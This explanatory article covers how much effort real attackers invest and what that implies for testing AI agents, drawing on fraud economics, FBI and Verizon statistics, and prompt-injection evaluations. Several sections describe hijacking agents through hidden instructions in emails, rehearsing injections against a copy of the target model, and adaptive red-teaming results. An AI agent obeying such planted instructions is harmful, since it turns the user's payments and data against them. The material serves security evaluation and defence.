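# How much effort real attackers make, and what that means for testing AI agents

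## Attacks on people, attacks on agents, and the question of effort

An AI agent is an AI system that reads outside content and takes actions for a user, such as sending email, running code or paying a bill. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to turn those actions against the user. Security researchers measure this risk by attacking agents and counting how often the attacks succeed. The results depend heavily on attacker effort, meaning the money, time, skill, research on the victim, testing against the agent and number of attempts that go into an attack. Most recorded online crime appears repetitive and low-effort, while many tests of agents use attacks that researchers refined over many rounds against the model being tested. Anyone deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use needs to know which kind of attack produced the test result and which kind the agent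 will face in use.

### Two messages in one inbox

In this invented example, a mid-sized company's accounts department uses an AI email assistant that reads the inbox, drafts replies and pays suppliers' invoices without asking a person first. All figures about the company and the assistant are also invented. One morning, the assistant receives two hostile messages.

A criminal sends much the same fake invoice to a huge number of firms, with a plausible supplier's name at the top and the criminal's own bank account at the bottom. This is phishing, in which the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts so that the recipient hands over money, passwords or data, or opens something harmful. Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as a business contact, or takes over a real contact's account, to redirect money or data. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3),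 which collects reports of BEC, describes it on its *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* page as "a sophisticated scam" on people and firms that transfer funds. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* notice on complaints up to 2021 adds that the criminal does not always ask for a transfer. Many BEC attacks are less sophisticated than IC3's description suggests. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* puts BEC at about 10.7 million attacks in the first quarter of 2026, largely low-effort, generic messages.

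Real attackers send fake invoices on a scale that leaves little room for crafting each one. Microsoft (2026) detected a campaign of more than a million emails between August 3 and 5, or about four a second. The senders posed as chief executives and told finance staff to make a bank transfer. They included a fabricated invoice and a made-up email thread between the executive and ServiceNow, a real software company. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reports that they wanted nearly $50,000 and quotes Microsoft's researchers on how AI now lets such criminals tailor emails to their recipients. Even a mass mailing therefore no longer has to be completely uniform.

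The other message in the assistant's inbox looks like a dull supplier enquiry. It contains a few sentences, placed where a person will not notice them, that tell the assistant to pay a certain account before it carries on with its work. Before sending this one, the attacker rented access to the same AI model, built a rough copy of the assistant and tried several hundred wordings on it, keeping whatever came closest to working.

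That is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system reading it obeys them instead of its user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar example, in which a vendor's email contains hidden text telling an agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studies the problem as agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to an old weakness in computing. Agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into a single input, and nothing in that input reliably separates the two. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such an attack may work without any direct input from the user.

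The fake invoice and the rehearsed message differ in both mechanism and effort, and these differences are easy to confuse. The invoice contains a lie and no commands, so an assistant that pays it has made the same mistake a clerk might make. The rehearsed message works only if the assistant takes orders from a stranger's email. But injections don't always take more effort than lies. A crude injection takes a minute to write, and a patient attacker can refine a lying email against a model just as thoroughly as an injection. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), several email agents caught every old phishing email from public collections but failed on lying emails optimised against them.

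Criminals also combine attacks on people with attacks on agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders posed as the target firm's founders or chief executives and wrote mostly to financial controllers. Their emails contained invoices for around $88,000 and offered a discount that was about to expire. To a human reader, this was ordinary invoice fraud, but the emails also contained an invisible instruction for any AI system that processed them. The final wording gives little evidence of how many drafts came before it, so it is hard to tell from the email whether the senders had tested the instruction on a particular agent.

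### Saying who the attacker is

A threat model states who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* more loosely, as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both attack and defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) provides more practical questions: what the attacker's goal is, what they know about the system, which actions they can take, who moves first and whether the game repeats. The paper is mainly about programs that misclassify doctored images, but the questions also apply to AI agents.

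The order of moves matters. If attackers have to commit to their messages first, the defender can collect those messages and learn to recognise them, but if attackers move second, they can shape their messages around whatever the defender built.

The threat model for the fake invoice is a sender who wants money from anybody, knows an address and perhaps an executive's name, has probably never heard of the assistant, and puts almost no effort into each recipient. The rehearsed message needs a different threat model, because its author wants money from this kind of assistant in particular, can query the same model the assistant uses, and can run hundreds of trials.

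An attacker like this does not need many resources. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that generates injections automatically, gives its attacker no access to the model's internals and no view of the agent or its defences. The attacker needs only a place to post content the agent might read, such as a hotel review, and the money to rent time on a leading AI model. The attacker's one real handicap is not knowing what the user will ask for that day, so a single planted text has to work across many different requests.

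### One assistant, two verdicts

Testers usually measure an agent's resistance to attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In an invented example, testers send the assistant 500 mass-mailed fake invoices and it pays one, so the attack success rate is 1/500, or 0.2%. They then send 500 messages of the rehearsed type and the assistant obeys 300, a rate of 60%. Both results are correct, but a purchasing manager who saw only the first would think the product much safer than one who saw only the second.

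Pooling the results does not help, because the overall rate depends on the mix of messages someone chose for the test set. If 5% of the messages are rehearsed, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 3.2%. If half are rehearsed, it is 30.1% for the same assistant.

CAISI found a gap of this kind in a real experiment, published in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich that places an agent in simulated settings such as an office or a bank. In every scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data designed to steer it to a different, harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date but was then one of the more resistant models. The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11% of the time. Red teamers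 (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the three other settings, although the red teamers had not designed them for those settings.

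The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. On five harmful tasks chosen by CAISI, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have included at least one success, so attacks were presumably much less likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. The tasks also ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom for them, but the average counts a success on any of them equally.

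An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing how many attempts were made and how they were counted. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a 1.4% attack success rate for the model in its browser extension with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment. The 1.4% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the chance that at least one in a hundred attempts succeeds could be much higher. Each model in the comparison faced between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so a 1.4% rate means about 30 to 45 successful hijacks. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

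Low numbers can also come from a weak attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injection, tried an automatic optimiser on its defended models. For most combinations of model and defence, none of the optimiser's candidates earned any reward, so it had nothing to improve on. The paper says that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims robustness only against fixed attacks, whose text the attacker chose without reference to the model under test.

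*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks automate the search for a wording that works, while defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on fixed templates for testing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that work since the early benchmarks changes the attack text in response to the model's behaviour, though often in scenarios borrowed from the older test sets.

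A naturalistic attack is a test attack copied from, or modelled on, what observers have seen real attackers do. The August fake-invoice campaign, with the names changed, would make a good one. Templates that researchers wrote for a benchmark take no effort to reuse, but they shouldn't be treated as realistic, because criminals may never have sent anything like them. The company with the invoice assistant therefore can't use a good score against such templates to judge how the assistant would do in either the worst case or a typical one.

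### Which attacks should the test contain?

The dispute is over whether a test should resemble the attacks an agent will usually face or the strongest attack someone could make.

Computer security has traditionally assumed a capable adversary. Designers are expected to assume that the enemy knows how the system works, a rule usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to language models. They judge a defence by how it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, who studies the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*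 describes an open competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, roughly 19,000 per model, and succeeded at least once against every model. By this standard, the fact that the assistant ignores a mass-mailed invoice is very weak evidence that it is secure.

Other researchers would start from what attackers have done. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers on defences mostly studied toy games unconnected to any specific security concern, and asked researchers to favour situations with a real-world motive. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point to abundant evidence that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and they want threat models to include costs. In slides for a talk of the same title, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) add that real defenders deal with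 the most likely threats first, and concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* observes that two billion internet users cannot each face a persistent personal enemy, since even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) asks why most users seem to come through each year unharmed when so many attacks are possible. Google searched an archive of the public web for instructions planted for AI systems and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, with little sophistication, although malicious ones were growing more common.

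Some of this disagreement is about what a test is for. Nasr and colleagues say outright that they are studying only whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to measure that difficulty and what an attack costs. The company with the invoice assistant has reason to ask both questions, because the messages criminals actually send will determine its losses next year, but somebody could send a message that does more damage.

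To get from there to an answer, someone first has to grade attacks by the effort they take, then estimate from fraud reports, breach reports and scans how often attackers go to each level of effort, and then test the agent at every grade. Arguing about weights makes sense only after these steps, when the company has a success rate for each grade of attack and an estimate of how many such messages will arrive and what one success would cost.

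## Grading effort and explaining why attackers economise

Researchers and reporters often rank attacks by "sophistication", which can refer to at least five kinds of effort: researching the victim, applying technical skill, testing the attack on the agent before sending it, making many attempts, and spending time and money on each extra target. An attack can involve a lot of one kind and almost none of the others. For example, a criminal who studies a company's suppliers for a week and then sends a single plain-text email has done much research but hardly any technical work.

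Business email compromise (BEC) often takes careful preparation but little technical skill. *A framework for securing email entrances and mitigating phishing impersonation attacks* (2023) describes the latest form of BEC as demanding thorough research from the criminal, but notes that people with no technical background can carry out social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines. *An application of cyberpsychology in Business Email Compromise (BEC)* (Buo, 2020) examines the case of Unatrac Holding, which lost over $11 million to criminals who used social engineering and fake invoices. Not every BEC attack takes this much preparation. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) notes that the techniques vary greatly in sophistication, and most of the BEC emails in Microsoft's count for early 2026 were generic.

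In *Targeted Threat Index*, Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2014) scored attackers' research and technical skill separately. They collected 817 suspicious emails from 10 civil society groups, most of which worked on China or Tibet. Each email got a score from 0 to 5 for how well it fitted its recipient, and any malware got a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how well it hid itself. More than half of the emails to the three Tibetan groups with the most submissions scored 3 or higher, which required relevant content and the name of a real person or organisation. One email to a China-focused group scored 5 because it claimed to come from the group's funder and mentioned a planned meeting that was not public. The malware was much less impressive, with no multiplier above 1.5.

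The score is the product of the two numbers. Gh0st RAT, an old and well-known spying tool, scored 6.25 (5 × 1.25) when it came with a convincing email. FinFisher, a professional commercial product, scored only 4 (2 × 2) in an attack on activists from Bahrain because the email was poor. The groups forwarded only emails they found suspicious, so the best-disguised ones may be missing. Multiplying the numbers also loses information. A personal email with crude malware (4 × 1) gets the same score as the FinFisher attack, although the two need different defences. A threat model should therefore record each kind of effort separately.

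Evaluators of chip cards also distinguish the effort of inventing an attack from the effort of repeating it. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they award points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. They score the attack twice, first for working it out and demonstrating it, then for repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions, and add the two scores. Work that takes between a day and a week gets 2 points in the first phase and 4 in the second. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the second phase gets no points, because anyone with the key can attack every card. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, describes the scaling of attacks as catastrophic.

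For AI agents, it also matters where the attacker practises. The defender can't see rehearsals on a rented model, but failed attempts on the live agent leave evidence the defender can use. An attack that took 500 rehearsals and one real attempt therefore gives the defender less to learn from than one that took 501 real attempts.

### Generic, tailored and optimised attacks

Three grades of effort are enough for most testing. A generic attack is one message or page aimed at many targets, with no research on the victim and no testing against the agent. A tailored attack is one the attacker writes for a particular organisation, person or workflow. An optimised attack is one the attacker revises repeatedly, using feedback from the target agent or a stand-in for it.

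| | Generic | Tailored | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the victim | None | Enough to fit one organisation, person or workflow | Any amount |
| Technical skill | Usually low | Often low | Enough to run tests, or to use a tool that runs them |
| Testing against the agent | None | Not necessary | Repeated |
| Number of attempts | One or a few on each of many targets | A few on each of a few targets | Many rehearsals, then as few as one real attempt |
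| Cost per target | A tiny fraction of a cent for email | Hours of work | Low if one text works on many agents, high otherwise |

Attackers send generic attacks in large numbers. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* covers 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users over five months. Attackers targeted an average of 17 million users a week, in hundreds of thousands of campaigns. The median campaign lasted one day.

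Some attacks fit two grades. In an invented example, one criminal spends a month testing hidden instructions on a popular email assistant, then sells the best wording to a buyer who mails it unchanged to a million addresses. The campaign is generic, because the buyer hasn't researched the recipients or tested anything. But the text is optimised, and it will hijack the assistant as often as if the seller had sent it. ENISA's division of labour helps here, because it assumes that one attacker writes the instructions and another follows them. A tester should treat this message as optimised when measuring the attack success rate, but should look at the buyer's costs when estimating how many such messages will arrive. Once the buyer has paid for the wording, those costs are close to those of any mass mailing.

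### What an attack earns and costs

A simple formula gives the profit an attacker can expect:

profit = N·p·v − F − N·c

N is the number of targets, p is the probability of success with each one, and v is the attacker's gain per success. F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once however many targets there are, and c is the cost per target. The figures in the next two cases are invented.

A criminal sends a generic email to 1,000,000 people. Each person has a 0.001% chance of paying, and each victim is worth $300, so on average ten people pay and bring in $3,000. Setup costs $500 and sending the emails costs another $500, at $0.0005 each, which leaves a profit of $2,000. The criminal would still make money with only four victims.

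A different criminal spends $200 on researching and writing to each of 50 firms, with no fixed cost. Each firm has a 2% chance of paying $140,000, which is roughly the average loss that BEC victims report to IC3. On average one firm pays, and the work costs $10,000 in total, so the expected profit is $130,000, or 65 times what the mass mailer earns.

As N grows, the cost of testing is spread over more emails, while the cost of researching recipients rises with each one added. Spending another $5,000 on testing the wording would add half a cent to the mass mailer's cost per email, and the profit would stay at about $2,000 if the number of victims rose from 10 to 27. Spending $200 on research into each recipient would cost $200 million. A mass attacker can therefore afford to test an attack long before it makes sense to research the victims.

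Even if tailored fraud pays 65 times as well, some criminals still send mass mailings, partly because a tailored campaign can lose all the money spent on it. With a 2% chance of success at each of 50 firms, there is a 36% chance that none of them pays and the criminal loses the whole $10,000, which a beginner may not be able to afford.

The 2% success rate also depends on the criminal already knowing which 50 firms to approach. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attackers cannot see in advance which targets will be profitable. Herley calls a target viable if an attack on it would succeed and bring in more than it cost. If one firm in 10,000 is viable, 50 firms picked at random would bring in $700 on average, against research costs of $10,000. To reach a 2% success rate, the criminal has to select firms by some visible feature about 200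 times as common among viable firms as among the rest. Such a feature would be hard to find. Even mammograms, after decades of work and millions of examples, flag women who have cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who do not.

The criminal then has to get hold of the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody discovers the fraud, so criminals use money mules, people who receive a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Herley estimates that a mule can make one or two transfers before they start to bounce, which makes mules scarcer than stolen passwords. That argument is about stolen bank passwords, but a BEC criminal also needs an account that will accept $140,000 and release it before anyone notices. If helpers keep half of the money, v falls to $70,000 and the expected profit to $60,000.

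Labour limits N. If the $200 per firm pays for a day's work, one person would need ten weeks for 50 firms and about twenty years for 5,000. Hiring more people would speed this up but wouldn't reduce the cost per firm.

The formula leaves out the risk of arrest. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats that risk as negligible for attackers on the internet and costs as their main constraint. A negligible risk is easier to believe for a $300 fraud than for a $140,000 one, which gives the victim and the police far more reason to trace the money. If the BEC criminal faced a 5% chance of a punishment they would pay $1 million to avoid (again an invented figure), the expected profit would fall by $50,000.

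### Why most people never see most attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, classifies attacks by how much the cost rises when the attacker doubles the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, the cost stays well below double. In a non-scalable attack it doubles, because each target takes separate work.

One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent $2,800 on minimum-wage labour, at one hour per target, could attack only 386 people. To match the spammer's income, this attacker would need to earn about 900,000 times as much per target.

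A better success rate can't close a gap like that. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails worked on 16% of people and personalised ones on 72%. Each email in the spam campaign earned $0.000008, so a 4.5-fold improvement would justify spending less than three thousandths of a cent more per email, which in 2010 ruled out any human involvement. AI has since made personal emails much cheaper to write, and *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 4.5-fold improvement with fully automated emails, from 12% to 54% of recipients clicking.

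The targeted attacker's other option is to find victims who are worth much more than average. This works only if a few targets hold most of the value and the attacker can tell which ones they are. Companies that regularly pay large invoices fit this description well. Most individuals don't, and spending an hour on one makes little sense when a mass mailing reaches them anyway. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would take far more effort than the names are worth.

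The paper on Nigerian scammers applies similar reasoning to scams that begin as mass mailings. The emails promise a share of a fortune and tell stories that most readers find ridiculous. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Scammers who can invent these stories could surely also claim to be from somewhere else.

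Herley argues that the silly story saves the scammer work. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence, and most people who reply to a plausible email will back out before they pay. An outlandish email puts these people off at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plausible email draws 1,000 replies and 10 payments, while an outlandish one draws 50 replies and 5 payments. Each payment is worth $1,500, and each reply costs the scammer $20 in time. The plausible email earns $15,000 but costs $20,000, so the scammer loses $5,000. The outlandish one earns $7,500 and costs $1,000, for a profit of $6,500.

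The paper includes no interviews with scammers about why they write as they do, and no test comparing the results of the two kinds of email. The explanation fits scammers' incentives, but habit and copying could produce the same emails. Even so, it is a good reason not to judge effort by how a message looks, since a crude email may come from a careless beginner or from someone who has worked out exactly who they want to reply.

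The same paper shows how quickly an attack stops being worthwhile as victims become rarer. Suppose a success earns 20 times what a failed attack costs, and the attacker, shown one viable and one non-viable person, can tell which is which 95% of the time. The most profitable strategy is to attack about 68% of the viable people if 1% of the population is viable, but only about 0.6% of them if 0.001% is. In a population of 10 million, the number of viable people attacked falls from about 68,000 to less than one. The hundred or so viable people in the second case are no better protected than those in the first, but finding them costs more than attacking them would earn.

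All of this applies to attackers who want money. The people who wrote to the Tibetan groups wanted information, and they kept tailoring their emails for years. Herley would add defences wherever criminals are clearly making money from a type of attack, and names spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation) as a possible example. Criminals are clearly making money from BEC, so companies still have reason to defend against this kind of tailored fraud.

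### The work-averse attacker

Herley's papers are mostly about the cost per target. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams look at the fixed cost of developing an attack, and ask how often mass attackers will develop a new one when they already have one that works. They study exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw, or vulnerability. Writing a new exploit takes time and expertise, while keeping an old one going takes little of either.

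An old exploit loses value as people install patches (software updates that fix the flaw). In the model, the number of machines still open to attack at time t is N·θ·e^(−λt), where N is the total number of machines, θ is the share that initially had the flaw, and λ is the rate of patching. If an exploit can reach a million machines on the first day and owners patch 90% of those still vulnerable every six months, it can reach 100,000 after six months and 10,000 after a year. The attacker keeps using it until the extra income from a new exploit would cover the cost of writing one. The wait is longer when the new exploit costs more to write and shorter when it would reach more new machines. A second flaw in the same version of the same program exposes no new machines, so the attacker has almost no reason to exploit it.

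The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from Symantec, a security company whose software logs the attacks it detects. The records, extracted in July 2013, covered more than a million machines, some for up to three years. The dataset began with 1,573 distinct attack signatures, the patterns Symantec's software uses to recognise an attack, and the researchers dropped 112 that could have referred to more than one vulnerability. The two million attack signatures in the paper's subtitle are actually 2,324,500 rows of data, each describing a pair of attacks on similar machines and the time between them.

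In every category of software, the most common kind of attack pair was two attacks on the same vulnerability. The later attack was more likely to exploit the same vulnerability than a different one until the gap between the two attacks reached about 800 days. At 1,000 days, about 20% of the attacks still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years.

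Attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, which seemed to make Internet Explorer an exception. But the second exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the first with different variable names, so it took almost no effort to write. Removing that pair brought the results back into line with the prediction. The researchers made this correction after seeing the data, but the explanation is good and is what the model would predict. The results for server software were mixed, with hardly any difference between attacks on a new version and second attacks on the same version.

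The statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The researchers could not tell which attacks came from the same person, so they inferred individual decisions from the combined behaviour of many attackers. They also offer other explanations for the slow turnover. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write exploits, or attackers struggle to find suppliers for the parts they need. The researchers consider the first explanation hard to reconcile with the busy underground markets in exploits, but they cannot rule it out.

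Symantec's software could also log only the attacks it recognised, so a new exploit might have gone unrecorded until the company wrote a signature for it. That would make attackers look slower than they were. The records describe attacks by mass attackers on ordinary software more than thirteen years ago. The model doesn't cover small groups that pick a valuable target and build an attack for it.

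The finding that mass attackers reuse what works is still fairly convincing, because the gaps between attacks show it directly and it doesn't depend on the weaker statistical results. The 800-day figure, however, depends on how fast people patched their machines and what a new exploit cost at the time, and neither number carries over to hidden instructions in an email. Allodi and colleagues note that their model still allows for the all-powerful attacker of traditional security, who exploits any weakness at will. In the model, this attacker is the case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

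## Estimating effort from fraud and breach reports

If attackers limit their effort in the way Herley and Allodi describe, records of real crime should contain many attacks that took little effort. Two annual reports are usually used to check this. IC3 reports what people and firms say they lost to online criminals, and the telecoms company Verizon analyses how intruders got into organisations. Neither report records how much effort an attack took, so readers have to infer it from the type of crime and allow for crimes that were never recorded.

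### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of the 26 types of crime listed in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, phishing, investment fraud and business email compromise (BEC) most clearly show the difference between common crimes and costly ones. The shares and means here are calculated from the FBI's counts and totals.

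| Type | Complaints | Share of complaints | Reported losses | Share of losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 19.0% | $0.216 billion | 1.0% | $1,127 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 7.2% | $8.649 billion | 41.4% | $118,500 |
| BEC | 24,768 | 2.5% | $3.047 billion | 14.6% | $123,005 |
| All other complaints | 719,284 | 71.3% | $8.966 billion | 42.9% | $12,465 |

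BEC is only the ninth most common type of complaint, but it is the second most costly. There are nearly eight times as many complaints about phishing as about BEC, but BEC losses are about 14 times as large as phishing losses. The attacker behind a typical complaint is therefore different from the one behind a typical lost dollar. The typical complaint involves someone sending low-effort messages to many people. More than half of the losses come from investment fraud and BEC, where criminals often talk to a victim for weeks or know who pays a firm's bills.

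The means include people who lost nothing. The FBI's overall average of $20,699 is total losses divided by all complaints. If only one in ten phishing complainants had lost money (an invented figure), those who did would have lost about $11,270 on average, ten times the mean in the table.

The 26 types add up to 768,452 complaints. About 240,000 others, nearly a quarter of the total, have no type. They account for less than 3% of losses, so they hardly affect each type's share of losses, but they do affect its share of complaints. Phishing, for example, is 19% of all complaints and 25% of those with a type.

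IC3 also gives each complaint only one type. If a criminal steals a password with a phishing email and then uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the victim may well file one complaint, and IC3 may record the loss under BEC. The share of losses that begin with phishing is therefore probably higher than the 1% recorded under phishing.

The FBI's definitions contain only descriptive hints about effort. The FBI calls BEC scams "sophisticated" and says that SIM swapping uses "unsophisticated" techniques. In a SIM swap, a criminal talks a phone company into moving a victim's number to another phone. SIM swap complaints have a mean loss of about $17,900, sixteen times the mean for phishing, so a crime that the FBI considers unsophisticated can still cause large losses.

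In March 2025, a person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that appeared to come from the title company, the firm handling the transfer of ownership. The email gave instructions for sending over $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The criminal had to know about the purchase to send that email, so this was a tailored attack. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank recalled the money because the FBI had already flagged the account. The Oregon loss is about 49 times the average loss per BEC complaint, but it counts as one complaint, as does a mass-mailed fake invoice that somebody paid.

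### How intruders got in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to someone who should not have it. The records come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and the victims are in 145 countries. Paying a fake invoice does not necessarily disclose any data, so some of the fraud in IC3's figures probably falls outside Verizon's breach count.

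For each breach, Verizon tries to identify how the intruder first got in. Excluding staff errors and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, 16% with phishing, 13% with credential abuse (the use of stolen or guessed logins) and 6% with pretexting. Verizon uses "phishing" for a message that the criminal sends and then waits for the victim to act on, and "pretexting" for a live exchange, often by phone, in which the criminal plays a role to win the victim's trust. The remaining third or so began in another way or in a way nobody established.

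A year earlier, exploited flaws accounted for 20% and credential abuse for 22%. Part of the large apparent shift from logging in with stolen passwords to breaking in through software comes from a change in how Verizon counts. Verizon added pretexting to the list this year, and some of those cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have stood at 16% without the new category, so the change in labeling accounts for three of the nine percentage points by which it fell.

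The ranking also depends on how attacks are categorized. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, adds phishing to credential abuse on the old basis and gets 32%, one point more than exploited flaws. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against attacks on logins and browsers and so benefits if they look important, but the addition is correct. Exploited flaws come first in Verizon's ranking, which splits attacks on people and passwords into several categories, but they roughly tie with those attacks when the categories are combined.

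Verizon also changed its sample. The previous edition had 12,195 breaches from 139 countries, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This year Verizon added contributors and collected many more records in bulk from publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign can hit hundreds of organisations through the same flaw, so adding campaigns could raise the share of breaches that involve exploited flaws even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

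Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 of the 22,000 breaches are the same kinds of cases as last year's, and that 20% of these still began with an exploited flaw. If 44% of the other 10,000 began that way, the overall share would be (2,400 + 4,400)/22,000, or 31%, and the whole increase would come from the added records. But some of the reported increase probably reflects a real change, because defenders did worse at patching. Organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

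### What each category can stand in for

The categories in both reports describe the crime or the way in, and each gives a rough clue to one kind of effort.

| Category | Effort it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (IC3 and Verizon) | Cheap sending to many people | It includes emails written for one person |
| Investment fraud (IC3) | Hours of conversation with each victim | The first message may have gone to thousands of people |
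| BEC (IC3) | Research on a firm and its payments | It includes mass-mailed fake invoices |
| Exploited flaw (Verizon) | Technical skill | Attackers reuse old exploits for years |
| Credential abuse (Verizon) | Money to buy a login, or work to steal one | The user of the login may have done neither |
| Pretexting (Verizon) | Live work on each target | A caller can read the same script to everyone |

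Effort is easiest to overestimate for exploited flaws, because breaking into software seems to require an expert. Verizon examined 991 flaws from the government list for which a research partner had detected attacks in the past year. Attackers exploited nearly half of them persistently, on 96% of days on average. About 80% of the persistently exploited flaws entered the public catalogue before 2024, so their exploits were probably old too.

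Verizon also modelled how attackers return to flaws, using six years of data on about 1,000 flaws. Once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, the chance that somebody exploits it in the next 30 days falls by roughly half. It halves again at 90 days and again at around nine months. Verizon's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity to develop exploits and maintain the systems that scan for vulnerable machines. That is close to the work-averse attacker of Allodi and colleagues, and the data are much newer. But these figures are for flaws, not victims. One expert with a new exploit could break into a thousand firms in a week, and all of them would appear in Verizon's 31%.

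Credential abuse is the only category with a price. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's report by Delinea, a company that sells login security, lists median prices on criminal markets of $700 for access to an ordinary user's account and $1,300 for an administrator's. A buyer needs little technical skill to get in. The price also doesn't measure the effort of stealing the login, since one piece of malware can collect thousands of logins and spread the effort across them.

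Investment fraud takes little effort per victim at first and much more later. Criminals often make contact through text messages, advertisements or dating apps, then move the victim to a private chat and show them fake profits, sometimes for months. The FBI attributes much of this fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These groups put many hours of labour into each victim but pay little for it, so a threat model that assumes conversation is expensive would underestimate them.

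Neither report has a category for testing against an AI agent. The categories also don't show how many drafts the criminal wrote or how many attempts failed before one worked. The reports can help separate generic attacks from tailored ones, but they provide almost no information about how common optimised attacks are.

### Totals that rest on a few large losses

The loss figures are also weak because a handful of answers can determine the total. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the distribution of losses, in which most victims lose little and a few lose vast amounts. Florêncio and Herley calculate that in one survey of 4,000 people, about three reported identity theft through phishing.

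Surveys magnify errors in people's answers by scaling them up to the whole population. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each dollar of claimed loss adds $200,000 to the estimate, and one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) threw out two implausible answers that would together have added $37.3 billion and tripled the result. Errors like these mostly push the total up, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero.

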